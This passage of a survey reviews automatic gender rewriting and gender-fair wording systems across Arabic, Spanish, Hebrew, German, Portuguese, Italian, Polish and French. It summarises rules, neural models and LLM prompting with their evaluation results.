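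| Original | *sa'ida* | *haqqan* | *bi-ma'rifatikunna* | *ya* | *sayyidat* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | glad | really | to know you | (form of address) | ladies |
| Whose gender | speaker | – | listeners | – | listeners |
| New version | *sa'id* | *haqqan* | *bi-ma'rifatikum* | *ya* | *sada* |

**Finding the gendered words.** A version of the language model BERT, trained on Arabic, labels every word for gender. It labels the main part of a word and any attached pronoun separately, because an Arabic word can mark two people's genders. In *bi-ma'rifatikunna*, only the ending *-kunna* ("you", for women) is gendered. The program then selects the words whose labels conflict with the user's request, which in this example are three of the five.

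**Proposing alternatives.** For each selected word, the program looks for a replacement in the training corpus, taking the preceding word into account where it can. If the corpus doesn't contain the word, a morphological generator builds the other form from a dictionary and inflection rules. If that fails too, a small neural network spells out up to three candidates. The generator and the network process the word without its sentence, so the program can end up with several possible sentences.

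**Choosing in context.** The language model then scores each complete sentence. It hides one word at a time, estimates the probability of the hidden word from all the others, and adds up the logarithms:

score = Σ ln p(word i | all other words)

The program returns the sentence with the highest score.

The table compares versions of this system on the development set, which the researchers used to tune it.

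| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole sentence | 78.97 | 79.84 | 79.14 |
| Three steps, corpus lookup only | 88.22 | 71.22 | 84.20 |
| Three steps, lookup and generator | 88.59 | 85.84 | 88.02 |
| Three steps, lookup, generator and small network | 88.46 | 86.74 | 88.11 |

Most of the gain in recall comes from the morphological generator, which needs no training data. The small network adds almost nothing. The system scored 88.42 on the test set after the researchers expanded its training data with 800,000 subtitles that it had rewritten itself.

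About 5.5% of the output sentences on the development set contained an error, and two-thirds of these errors came from the first step. The model labels 98.9% of words correctly, but about 90% of words have no gender, so labeling every word "no gender" would be around 90% accurate. Errors were more common when the user asked for a female listener.

The system can also correct translations. Google Translate's Arabic output scored 13.59 BLEU against the all-male references and 10.96 against the all-female ones. Rewriting raised the scores to 13.71 and 13.23, closing most of the gap. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) describes a web tool that does this rewriting for users, from Arabic or English input. The paper leaves third-person references, such as "he" and "she", to future work.

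### The 2022 shared task

*The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022) invited other teams to try the same problem on 5,000 newly annotated subtitles. None of the five teams beat the existing system, which scored 87.78. The winning team, from Microsoft in Cairo, scored 75.42.

Punctuation explains much of the gap. Most teams used networks that rewrite the whole sentence, and these often changed the punctuation. When the organisers removed punctuation before scoring, a Moroccan team's score rose from 55.45 to 87.04, almost level with the existing system's 87.65. That team had used the existing system's first step to mark the words that needed changing, and a network for the rest. Once the words to change have been marked, a general network can apparently inflect them about as well as the dictionary-based method.

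### Changing one noun and everything that agrees with it

The Arabic systems need thousands of sentences that people have rewritten by hand. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by learning agreement from ordinary sentences. Its goal is to balance a language model's training data, so that female engineers appear as often as male ones.

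Their Spanish example is *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled"). The program first identifies each word's dictionary form, grammatical features and place in the syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. It then changes *ingeniero* to feminine, infers which other words must change, and produces their new forms, resulting in *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*.

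The inference step uses a Markov random field, a model that gives a probability to every combination of features across the tree. For each word i and the word j it depends on, the model multiplies two scores:

P(features | tree) ∝ ∏ keep(i) × agree(i, j)

The first score favours leaving words alone. It equals α, a number above 1, if word i keeps its original features, and 1 if it changes. The second score is high when the features of the two words fit together, given their parts of speech and grammatical relation. *Alemán* depends on the noun and has no words depending on it, so it becomes feminine if

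agree(feminine, feminine) > α × agree(masculine, feminine)

The model learns the agreement scores from 14,187 Spanish and 5,241 Hebrew sentences that linguists have analysed, so it can learn that verbs mark gender in Hebrew but not in Spanish.

Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences for the test. Scoring excludes the noun that the program was told to change. The baseline is a few hand-written agreement rules. F1 weights precision and recall equally.

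| Language | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Rules | 96.97 | 51.45 | 67.23 | 86.32% |
| Spanish | Model | 92.74 | 73.95 | 82.29 | 89.52% |
| Hebrew | Rules | 89.04 | 40.12 | 55.32 | 83.63% |
| Hebrew | Model | 87.07 | 62.35 | 72.66 | 86.75% |

The last column looks better than the recall because it also counts the many words that needed no change. The model still missed a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. These sentences averaged 37 words, far more than film subtitles.

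The program's design causes some of its misses. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), the program may change *ingeniero* and leave *escritor* masculine, because two nouns joined by "and" don't usually need the same gender. The tree doesn't record that both nouns describe one person. Adding that information would create loops in the tree, and the program could no longer calculate the probabilities exactly.

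Imperfect rewrites were still useful as training data. Zmigrod and colleagues added them to a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages (French, Hebrew, Italian and Spanish) and trained new language models. They measured stereotyping by comparing the probabilities of phrases such as *el ingeniero bueno* ("the good engineer", masculine) and *la ingeniera buena* (feminine). The gap shrank by an average factor of 2.5, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

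Swapping only the nouns, as researchers had done in English, made the models' grammar worse. In the engineer example, the original Spanish model gave grammatical phrases higher probability than mismatches such as *el ingeniera bueno*, with an average log ratio of 3.25. Swapping reduced this to 0.25, while the tree-based method raised it to 4.05. The tree-based rewrites made the model's grammar worse only in Hebrew.

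### Spanish sentences without a noun

Jain and colleagues tried this program on short conversational Spanish and got the right alternative for only 1% of sentences. It needs a noun for a person, and sentences like *Estoy confundido* ("I am confused") don't have one. Adding adjectives that describe character raised the figure to 9%.

Their own method follows the English approach, with rules first and a neural network second. The rules are based on the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. *Creo que es correcta* ("I think it is correct") contains no noun that determines the gender, so the rules also produce *correcto*. In *la solución es correcta*, the noun *solución* requires the feminine, so the rules don't change the sentence. Participles change after *estar* ("to be") but not after *haber* ("to have"), as in *he enviado* ("I have sent").

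The researchers applied the rules to film subtitles and trained a network on about 2.2 million sentence pairs, roughly half of them unchanged. They tested it on more subtitles and on sentences from an industry partner. The table gives the number of wrongly converted words per 100 sentences.

| Test sentences | To switch: rules | To switch: network | To leave alone: rules | To leave alone: network |
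|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles that fit the rules | 6.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Partner's sentences that fit the rules | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Partner's other sentences | – | 57.3 | – | 3.3 |

The network was supposed to handle sentences that the rules can't process, but it usually left the gendered words in those sentences unchanged, so the method needs rules for many more sentence patterns. The network also invented words, such as *emperbilidad* for *disponibilidad* ("availability").

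A classifier that marked which sentences to switch reduced the 57.3 errors to 33.4 but nearly doubled the errors in sentences that should have stayed the same. As in Arabic, deciding what to change was harder than forming the new word. Part of that decision is telling people from objects, which the program doesn't do.

### When the target gender is missing

All these methods need a target gender. Habash and colleagues suggest showing both forms when the reader's gender is unknown, but a letter to thousands of customers can't include two versions of every sentence, or four if the writer's gender is unknown too.

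The masculine and feminine forms may both be wrong for a non-binary person. Reinflection does not produce neutral wording, or the new pronouns and endings that Savoldi and colleagues note make non-binary people more visible. Alhafni and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2020. They knew of no published sociolinguistic research on such alternatives in Arabic, but mentioned grassroots efforts such as the Ebdal Project.

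Newer language models may make inflection easier, but choosing the right form still requires knowing which gender is meant. *YallaMorph* (2026) tests whether models such as GPT-5.4 can produce Arabic words from a dictionary form and a list of grammatical features, so the prompt still has to specify the form. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested chose masculine forms when the English left gender open. Command R often chose feminine forms, which can misrepresent men instead of women.

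Arabic has some neutral wording. "I write" is *aktub* for everyone, while "I am a writer" is *ana katib* for a man and *ana katiba* for a woman. A program could therefore sometimes replace the noun with a verb. It couldn't learn this from the Arabic corpora, because their annotators had to keep the number of words the same.

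## Paired forms and new endings in German, French, Portuguese, Italian and Polish

Most languages with grammatical gender have no established neutral forms, so some writers create them. A paired form joins the masculine and the feminine, as in German *Student\*innen* for *Studenten* and *Studentinnen* ("students"). A neomorpheme is a new ending that replaces both, as in Portuguese *alunes* for *alunos* and *alunas* (also "students"). Both kinds usually fit into the original sentence, whereas standard neutral words often require rephrasing. A program still has to find every word that refers to a person and correct the agreement. The best systems for German, Portuguese, Italian and Polish make roughly a third to two-thirds of the necessary changes.

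### How the forms work

| Language | Kind of form | Example | Usual wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Pair with a gender star | *Student\*innen* | *Studenten* | students |
| French | Pair with a raised dot | *étudiant·es* | *étudiants* | students |
| Polish | Full pair | *pacjenci i pacjentki* | *pacjenci* | patients |
| Portuguese | New ending *-e* | *um grupo de alunes* | *um grupo de alunos* | a group of students |
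| Italian | New ending *-ə* | *unə scienziatə* | *uno scienziato* | a scientist |

Amrhein and colleagues list six paired forms in German. *Studentinnen und Studenten*, *StudentInnen* and *Student/innen* refer only to women and men. *Student_innen*, *Student:innen* and *Student\*innen* add a sign before the feminine ending to include non-binary people as well. In the plural, articles and adjectives are the same for men and women, so only the noun changes. In the singular they differ, so "with a student" becomes *mit einem\*r Schüler\*in*.

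In Polish, writers have to pair some verbs as well. "They walked" is *szli* for men or a mixed group and *szły* for women, so a writer can use *szli/szły* or the shorter *sz\*li/ły*. These examples come from *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025).

French has several competing spellings. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) searches for *auteur·ice*, *auteur(ice)* and *auteurICE* ("author"), along with full pairs such as *un ou une* ("a"). Some French writers also use new words, such as the pronoun *iel* for singular "they". *FairTranslate* uses *iel*, *un.e* for "a" and *lea* for "the". Its scoring needed a dictionary of alternatives to accept other forms as well, such as *ul* for *iel*.

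*A Rewriting Approach for Gender Inclusivity in Portuguese* (Veloso, Coheur and Ribeiro, 2023) reports that most guides replace the masculine *-o* and feminine *-a* with *-e*. If the masculine already ends in *-e*, the new form takes *-u*, so *aquele* ("that") becomes *aquelu*. In *Aquelu menine é minhe filhe* ("That kid is my child"), four of the five words have a new ending. The guides disagree about what should replace the pronoun *ele* ("he"), and *elu*, *ile*, *ilu*, *éle* and *el* are all in use. The guides tend to reject the endings in *todxs* and *tod@s* ("all") because neither people nor screen-reading software can pronounce them.

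In place of gendered endings, Italian writers use an asterisk, the letter *u* or the schwa (*ə*), a vowel symbol from the phonetic alphabet. Some use *ɜ* for the plural. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) compares these endings with rephrasing. *Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici* ("I like being surrounded by my friends") has seven words. One neutral version with standard words has thirteen and means "I like that there are people around me who I consider my friends". With asterisks, the sentence becomes *Mi piace essere circondat\* da\* mie\* amic\** and still has seven words. Some people choose the new endings for themselves because they make non-binary people visible, while rephrasing only hides gender.

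### Translating German into English and back

Amrhein and colleagues needed pairs of gendered and gender-fair German sentences to train a rewriter. As in their backward augmentation for English, they started with real gender-fair text and produced the gendered version automatically. For German, they used translation software, which tends to use the masculine, instead of hand-written conversion rules.

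They first searched a large web collection for sentences with paired forms, using simple patterns such as any word ending in *\*innen*. They then translated these sentences into English and back into German with two models that Facebook released in 2019. English "student" doesn't show gender, but its German translation usually has to be masculine or feminine. In a manual check of 100 sentences, paired forms came back as generic masculines about 90% of the time. The method produced 8.8 million sentence pairs.

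Translating a sentence twice also changes words that have nothing to do with gender. One of their sentences means "For every encounter with a student is different, and the families are different too". It came back as "Because every encounter with a student is different, the families are different too", which turns two separate statements into a cause and its effect. A rewriter trained on such pairs would learn to rephrase sentences unnecessarily.

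**Merging.** To prevent this, the researchers took only the masculine words from the round-trip translation and put them into the original sentence. Their program looks for the most similar word in the translation, using a standard measure of spelling:

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both words

*Schüler\*in* has ten characters and *Schüler* has seven, all of which match, so the similarity is 14/17, or 0.82. The program accepts a similarity of 0.6 or more. *Köch\*in* and *Koch* ("cook") reach only 6/11, or 0.55, because the vowel changes. When the program can't match every paired form, it uses the whole round-trip translation, including any unrelated changes. Merging can also leave grammatical errors, but only in the input, so the rewriter doesn't learn to write them.

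**Prompting for singular forms.** Paired forms are much more common in the plural than in the singular, so the researchers had a German language model continue openings such as *Ein\*e Leiter\*in* ("a leader"). They kept sentences with singular forms, but dropped those that began with the prompt unless they contained another paired form. This added about 3.4 million pairs.

**Gender control.** Most of the inputs so far were masculine, so the rewriter would rarely see a feminine noun it had to change. The researchers therefore retrained the English-to-German model with a label for the requested gender. They made its training data by splitting existing pairs, so a sentence about *Schülerinnen und Schüler* ("pupils") became one feminine and one masculine sentence. When they asked for feminine forms, the share of masculine ones fell from 90% to 36%.

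The final training data also contained unchanged gender-fair sentences and, as in English, 30% of sentences with nothing to rewrite.

### How well the German system works

The comparison system was a set of German rules from *Supporting Gender-neutral Writing in German* (Diesner-Mayer and Seidel, 2022), which presents a web application that marks generic masculines and suggests replacements. On 238 news articles, the rules found about 88% of the generic masculines and gave grammatical suggestions for about 94% of those, or about 83% of the total. *INCLUSIFY* (Pomerenke, 2022) describes a few similar German tools and provides a dataset for comparing them.

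Amrhein and colleagues tested both approaches on 1,200 sentences from German news articles of the 1990s, with equal shares of masculine and feminine forms and of singular and plural forms. They also used 300 sentences that needed no rewriting. The table gives the word error rate.

| System | Gendered sentences | Nothing to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 20.56% | 0.00% |
| Diesner-Mayer and Seidel's rules | 15.01% | 0.17% |
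| Round-trip translation alone | 17.95% | 0.13% |
| With merging | 16.36% | 0.29% |
| With merging and prompting | 15.37% | 0.27% |
| With merging and gender control | 14.02% | 0.17% |
| With all three | 13.18% | 0.17% |

Each addition helped, but the best model removed only 36% of the error in the unchanged text, compared with about 95% for the English systems of 2021. The next table splits the result by the form of the words to be rewritten.

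| System | Masculine | Feminine | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 19.07% | 22.05% | 24.06% | 15.98% |
| Rules | 7.81% | 22.22% | 18.55% | 10.39% |
| Best model | 13.33% | 13.03% | 19.69% | 4.67% |

The model removes 71% of the error in plurals, where usually only the noun changes, but only 18% in the singular, where articles, adjectives and pronouns change too. The rules do slightly better than the model in the singular, despite the extra training data.

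The rules have almost no effect on feminine forms because they weren't written to change them. On masculine forms they make far fewer errors than the model. The model's better overall score therefore depends on the equal split in the test. If m is the masculine share of the text, the two systems are level when

7.81m + 22.22(1 − m) = 13.33m + 13.03(1 − m)

which gives an m of about 0.62. Amrhein and colleagues balanced the test because masculine forms dominate the original articles. On an ordinary selection of those articles, the rules would probably have scored better. They are also a reasonable choice for anyone who only wants to replace generic masculines.

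Rule-based rewriting has other limits, however. Diesner-Mayer and Seidel's program can rewrite *Strassenbauarbeiter* ("road construction worker"), where the gendered noun comes last, but not *Arbeitergesetz* ("employee legislation"), where it comes first. It also misses nouns that aren't in its database.

The model rewrites words that refer to specific people as well as those used generically. Amrhein and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the input may already misgender someone, especially if it is a machine translation. That argument is good when the input is an unchecked translation, but not when the author of the text knows which forms the person uses.

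### What 294 volunteers thought

Amrhein and colleagues also asked people whether the imperfect output was an improvement. They recruited 294 volunteers through newsletters and social media channels of groups against gender discrimination, such as Transgender Network Switzerland and Zurich Pride. Of the volunteers, 141 were female, 82 non-binary, 55 male and 16 of another gender.

Each volunteer read six paragraphs, including game instructions, an insurance company's privacy policy and the leaflet for a birth control pill. The paragraphs were a mix of originals, model rewrites and human rewrites, and the volunteers didn't know which was which. They rated how much they agreed with the statement "This text is gender-fair" on a scale from 1 to 5.

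| Paragraph | Original | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game instructions | 1.27 | 1.86 | 4.03 |
| Leaflet for the pill | 2.18 | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six | 1.79 | 2.93 | 3.98 |

The model's version scored higher than the original for every paragraph. But its average score was just below the midpoint of the scale, so the volunteers as a group did not agree that its output was gender-fair. The game instructions contain only singular generic masculines, the kind of form the model handles worst.

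Afterwards, 201 volunteers (68%) disagreed that they would prefer an error-free text without gender-fair wording to a gender-fair one with errors, and 51 agreed. Amrhein and colleagues conclude that "users prefer errors over bias". This is true of these volunteers but may not be true of German speakers in general, many of whom dislike paired forms even without errors. The researchers reply that people who don't want such forms needn't use a rewriter. Writers have that choice, but if a company rewrites its website, its readers get the new forms whether they want them or not.

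### Portuguese: rules for a new ending

Round-trip translation needs a translation model and plenty of gender-fair text. Veloso and colleagues found too little such text in Portuguese, and the text they did find was inconsistent. For example, one social media user wrote *minha amigue* ("my friend"), with a feminine "my" and a neutral "friend". A model trained on such sentences would learn the inconsistency.

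They therefore wrote rules for *elu* and the *-e* ending. The program uses the Stanza parser and a database of word meanings that lists which nouns denote people. It then changes those nouns and the words that depend on them. In *João foi levado a jantar* ("João was taken out to dinner"), for example, *levado* becomes *levade*. The program also removes definite articles before names and replaces a few nouns with existing neutral words, such as *menino* ("boy") with *criança* ("child").

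The rules produced neutral versions of 25,000 sentences, 5,000 from each of five kinds of text. Veloso and colleagues used these to train M2M100, a multilingual translation model, to "translate" from Portuguese into Portuguese. This is forward augmentation, as in the first English systems, but with a model that had already been trained on Portuguese. A researcher rewrote another 500 sentences by hand for the test. The table shows the word error rate.

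| Text | Unchanged | Rules | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 15.07% | 7.89% | 7.56% |
| News | 15.43% | 4.98% | 8.03% |
| Film dialogue | 21.93% | 7.95% | 8.19% |
| Social media | 14.22% | 5.27% | 7.35% |
| Simple sentences | 26.45% | 7.02% | 6.20% |
| Average | 18.63% | 6.62% | 7.47% |

The rules removed 64% of the error on average and the neural model 60%. Because the tests differ, these figures are not directly comparable with the German result, which looks much worse. The Portuguese references follow the same conventions as the rules, and many changes replace only the final vowel. Some of the remaining error reflects reasonable disagreement, since human rewrites of 100 of the sentences differed from each other by 2.15%. For example, one annotator changed *diabo* ("devil") to *diabe*, while another left it unchanged.

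Adjectives cause many of the mistakes. In *Bom dia, senhora* ("Good morning, madam"), *bom* ("good") describes the morning, but the rules changed it along with *senhora* and produced *Boe dia, senhore*. The rules also neutralised the number in "victim number two".

The neural model avoided some of these errors but sometimes changed the wrong word. In a sentence about someone standing in the coldest part of a building, it left the adjective describing the person masculine and gave "cold" the neutral ending. But it could apply the ending to words that weren't in its training sentences, such as *soprador* ("blower", as in "whistle-blower"), which it turned into *sopradore*.

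### Italian: translating with the asterisk and the schwa

Piergentili and colleagues tested whether language models can use new endings when they translate from English. Their benchmark, Neo-GATE, has 841 English sentences that don't reveal anyone's gender. The Italian references contain placeholders, which a researcher can replace with any set of endings. With the asterisk, "The department chair said they might hire new professors" becomes:

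*L\* direttor\* del dipartimento ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuov\* professor\**

For each of the four words with an asterisk, the benchmark lists the masculine, feminine and new form. The scores for a set of translations are:

coverage = listed words found in any form / all listed words

accuracy = words found in the new form / listed words found in any form

coverage-weighted accuracy = coverage × accuracy = words found in the new form / all listed words

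Suppose a model writes *L\** and *direttor\** correctly, leaves *nuovi* masculine and uses *docenti* ("lecturers") for "professors". Its coverage is 3/4, its accuracy is 2/3, and its combined score is 2/4. *Docenti* is the same for men and women, but it doesn't count because it isn't on the list.

A separate score counts new endings in the wrong place per 100 listed words. The table shows both scores for the two best models, along with the number of sample translations in the prompt.

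| Model | Ending | Examples | Combined score | Misplaced endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Asterisk | 0 | 42.60 | 45.78 |
| GPT-4 | Asterisk | 8 | 55.91 | 44.74 |
| GPT-4 | Schwa | 0 | 28.24 | 72.77 |
| GPT-4 | Schwa | 8 | 58.78 | 46.87 |
| Mixtral | Asterisk | 0 | 13.35 | 52.20 |
| Mixtral | Asterisk | 4 | 48.97 | 84.31 |

Even GPT-4 at its best produced nearly as many misplaced endings as correct ones. Mixtral did worse with one schwa example, producing roughly two misplaced endings for every listed word. It translated "I hope the shaman can help us" as *Sperə che lə sciamanə possa aiutarci*. The schwa is right for the shaman, but the *-o* in *spero* ("I hope") marks the first person, not the masculine. Another translation turned *silenzio* ("silence") into *silenziə*. The model seems to have learned to replace final vowels whether or not they mark a person's gender.

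Two other models hardly used the endings. Without examples, Llama 2 scored 0.32 with the asterisk, and Tower, a translation model, never wrote a new ending. All four models are old, and later ones may do much better.

### Why rare endings are hard

Language models read and write text in pieces, and they usually split a common word into fewer pieces than a rare one. A widespread method, byte pair encoding, builds the list of pieces from a large body of text. It starts with single characters, joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often, and repeats this thousands of times. A common word such as *amico* ("friend") may become a single piece. *Amicə* is too rare for that, so a model may have to assemble it from *amic* and *ə*, or from smaller pieces.

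The model has learned the meaning and use of *amico* from many examples of that piece, and little of this may carry over to an unfamiliar sequence. It must also produce the rare piece *ə* for every article, adjective and participle that agrees with the noun, although the usual vowel is far more likely after each stem. If it produces the usual vowel even once, the sentence mixes gendered and neutral forms.

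Earlier research identified splitting words as a major cause of errors with English neopronouns, so Piergentili and colleagues suspect that it also causes trouble for Italian endings. Tower's published fine-tuning data contains three schwas, all in English text, and no asterisks, which may explain why the model never used either ending on its own.

The results only partly support this explanation. GPT-4 did worse with the schwa than with the asterisk when it had no examples, but slightly better in its best set-up, which used eight examples. The test used *ə* for the singular and *ɜ* for the plural, so the schwa was also grammatically harder. The companies behind most of these models haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't easily separate the causes. Portuguese *-e* avoids using a rare character, but *alunes* is still a rare word.

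### Training a small model or prompting a larger one

Fine-tuning can give a model many more examples of a rare ending than a prompt can hold. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*. They took 2,278 Italian translations of English sentences that leave gender open and wrote a schwa version of each by hand. They tested the models on gendered Italian versions of the Neo-GATE sentences, with minor changes to fit their own schwa guidelines.

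| Model | Parameters | Method | Combined score | Misplaced endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT5-base | 220 million | Further training | 66.96 | 16.14 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | Further training | 47.56 | 17.39 |
| mT0-base | 580 million | Further training | 21.82 | 7.91 |
| Ministral | 8 billion | Prompt with 32 examples | 30.82 | 25.45 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Prompt with 16 examples | 23.60 | 28.32 |

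IT5, a model trained specifically on Italian, scored more than twice as high as Ministral, although it has only about one thirty-sixth as many parameters. A couple of thousand hand-written pairs can therefore be enough to teach a small model much of the task. But larger models didn't always do better among those that were trained, since mT0 is larger than IT5 and did much worse.

IT5 still got a third of the listed words wrong or left them out. Neo-GATE sentences have about three such words each, so if the errors were independent, about 30% of the sentences would have every ending right (0.67³). Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, so the real share may be higher, but a person would still have to check the output.

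In a sample of outputs, Mainardi and colleagues found that models missed some words that needed a neutral ending and changed others that were already neutral. One model wrote *lə miə amicə tedesca* ("my German friend"), where the feminine *tedesca* ("German") doesn't agree with the neutral words before it. Another wrote *atletə* for *atleta* ("athlete"), which is already the same for a man and a woman.

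The comparison doesn't show that training works better than prompting in general. The prompted models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Mainardi and colleagues didn't test a leading commercial model. GPT-4's score of 58.78 is closer to IT5's, but GPT-4 was translating from English, which is a different task.

### Polish: training models to follow gender-fair instructions

Wróblewska and Żuk used far more hand-written data. Their Polish training set has 23,532 examples, each with an instruction, a text and a gender-fair version of that text. The texts come from laws, parliamentary debates and a balanced collection of general Polish. Two linguists rewrote each text independently, and a third reviewed the results. About 78% of the changes are masculine-feminine pairs, and the rest are feminine or neutral expressions. The dataset has no non-binary forms because Wróblewska and Żuk consider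 them not yet standardised.

Their task differs from the German one because masculine words that refer specifically to men should stay. A model also should not change *rodzic* ("parent"), a masculine noun for a parent of any gender, or *komitet* ("committee"), which doesn't refer to a person. If a named director is a woman, *dyrektor* should become the feminine *dyrektorka* instead of a pair.

Before comparing a model's text with the reference, the scoring program expands every pair into its full masculine and feminine words and ignores their order, which avoids some of the trouble with competing conventions. For example, *student/studentka* and "*studentka* or *student*" count as the same answer. Precision and recall then measure only the words that the rewrite should add. The table shows the results for Bielik-11B, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters.

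| Version of Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| With examples in the prompt | 1.20 | 5.10 | 1.94 |
| With English guidelines in the prompt | 1.73 | 15.34 | 3.11 |
| After training | 72.68 | 65.09 | 68.68 |
| After training, with English guidelines | 58.67 | 59.24 | 58.95 |

The original model's score is partly due to vague instructions. One prompt is a request for a text without "harmful and excluding" content and doesn't mention gender. Detailed guidelines raised recall to 15%, but precision stayed below 2% because the model made many other changes. After training, the guidelines made the results worse. Training also reduced the model's general knowledge only slightly, with accuracy on a Polish exam benchmark falling from 56.56% to 55.74%.

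The trained model's BLEU score of 95.22 means little, because the linguists changed only about 2% of the words in the underlying texts. The model still missed about a third of the required words. Wróblewska and Żuk tested only open models with up to 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much training a stronger model would need.

They also trained Bielik-11B to translate between English and gender-fair Polish. Translating into Polish requires knowledge about the world as well as grammar. "Patients rated Medifem positively" needs the feminine *pacjentki* because Medifem is a women's clinic, while the patients of an ordinary eye clinic need a paired form. On the human-written test, training lowered the English-to-Polish BLEU score from 41.49 to about 34, though BLEU is a poor measure of gender-fair wording. A person rated 114 of the model's Polish translations from 1 to 5. Those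 with the highest BLEU scores averaged 4.05 for completeness, and those with the lowest averaged 1.33. For gender inclusivity, the averages were closer, at 4.25 and 3.58.

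## Rephrasing with existing neutral words in French and Italian

Rephrasing removes gender by using words the language already has. Unlike new endings, it suits formal writing, but it often makes sentences longer and can change their meaning. A French system that swaps nouns by rule removes just over two-thirds of the word errors on its own test. In a 2025 comparison of language models for Italian, the best model made 89% of the test sentences neutral with its best prompt. No open model reached 60% by prompting alone.

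### Strategies for neutral wording

*Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) compared 30 guidelines on inclusive writing, 15 for English and 15 for Italian, from bodies such as the European Union, the United Nations and universities. The table shows the main strategies for Italian.

| Strategy | Gendered wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Word with one form for all genders | *professore*, "professor" | *docente*, "teacher" |
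| Collective noun | *i professori*, "the professors" | *il personale docente*, "the teaching staff" |
| Relative clause | *del fruitore*, "of the user" | *di chi fruisce*, "of whoever uses it" |
| Passive | *Il richiedente presenta la domanda*, "The applicant hands in the application" | *La domanda va presentata*, "The application must be handed in" |
| Impersonal construction | *Il candidato decade dal diritto*, "The candidate loses the right" | *Si decade dal diritto*, "One loses the right" |
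| Imperative | *Il cittadino deve allegare un documento*, "The citizen must attach a document" | *Allega un documento*, "Attach a document" |
| Omission | *facilita allo studente diverse operazioni*, "makes several tasks easier for the student" | *facilita diverse operazioni*, "makes several tasks easier" |

Replacing a gendered noun is often not enough to make a sentence neutral. In *Il professore è tenuto a rispondere* ("The professor must answer"), a writer can replace *il professore* with *l'insegnante* ("the teacher"), which has the same form for men and women. But *tenuto* ("obliged") is still masculine, so *è tenuto a* also has to change, for example to *deve* ("must"). The Italian guidelines mainly cover nouns, with little on adjectives, pronouns and verbs.

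Passive and impersonal constructions work even when no neutral noun exists, but they drop information. *La domanda va presentata* doesn't mention the applicant, so another sentence has to make clear who must apply.

Some words have no good substitute. Italian has no neutral word for a son or daughter, and "person who was conceived or adopted" is too clumsy for most texts. The strategies in the guidelines also don't work for the everyday sentence *Non sono mai stato lì* ("I have never been there", said by a man). Piergentili suggests *Non ho mai messo piede lì* ("I have never set foot there"), which is neutral and natural but takes some creativity to find.

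Neutral wording also tends to be longer. When professional translators neutralised 750 Italian sentences from European Parliament debates, the average length rose by about 9%, from 24.7 words to 27.0.

### Collective nouns in French

GeNRe, the French system by Doyen and Todirascu, uses only collective nouns, such as *lectorat* ("readership") for *lecteurs* ("readers"), so it can't neutralise a reference to one person. French speakers tend to object less to this method than to spellings like *professeur·e*, because it adds no new symbols.

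The program relies on a dictionary with 315 entries. Doyen and Todirascu took 105 from a linguist's list of 138 French collective nouns and found 46 more in the media and online. The other 164, more than half of the dictionary, cover a single narrow topic. They are words for the speakers of a language, such as *anglophonie* for *anglophones* ("English speakers"). A script generated these words, and the researchers checked them.

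The program rewrites a sentence in three steps. In *les citoyens seront en contact direct avec la Commission* ("citizens will be in direct contact with the Commission"), it first finds *citoyens* and looks up its collective noun, *citoyenneté*. It then searches for the words that depend on the noun, here the article *les* and the verb *seront*. Finally, it changes their forms to match the new noun. This should give *la citoyenneté sera*, but the program wrote *la citoyenneté seront*, with the verb still in the plural.

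A parser alone is unreliable for finding the dependent words. Only about one in ten of the words that spaCy's parser linked to the noun needed to change. Adding handwritten rules raised this to 77%, and raised the share of necessary words found from 71% to 83%. Inflecting the dependent words is also unreliable. An existing tool for French word forms inflected 73% of them correctly, and further rules for participles and object pronouns raised this only to 75%.

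Doyen and Todirascu used the rules' output to train two small neural models, T5-small and M2M100, on 60,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia and 60,000 from the European Parliament. They also tested Claude 3 Opus, a model from February 2024, with three prompts: to replace generic masculines with collective nouns of its own choice, to replace them with nouns supplied from the dictionary, and to correct the grammar of the rules' output. The table gives the word error rate on 250 sentences from each source.

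| System | Wikipedia | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 12.61% | 12.45% |
| Rules | 4.03% | 3.81% |
| T5-small | 6.73% | 4.26% |
| M2M100 | 6.57% | 4.25% |
| Claude 3 Opus, own choice of nouns | 13.87% | 10.71% |
| Claude 3 Opus, nouns from the dictionary | 4.70% | 4.20% |
| Claude 3 Opus, correcting the rules' output | 11.28% | 8.99% |

The rules remove 68% of the error on Wikipedia and 69% on the parliamentary sentences, while the 2021 English rules remove about 95%. The French test is also easier than ordinary text in one respect, because the researchers selected sentences that contain a noun from the dictionary.

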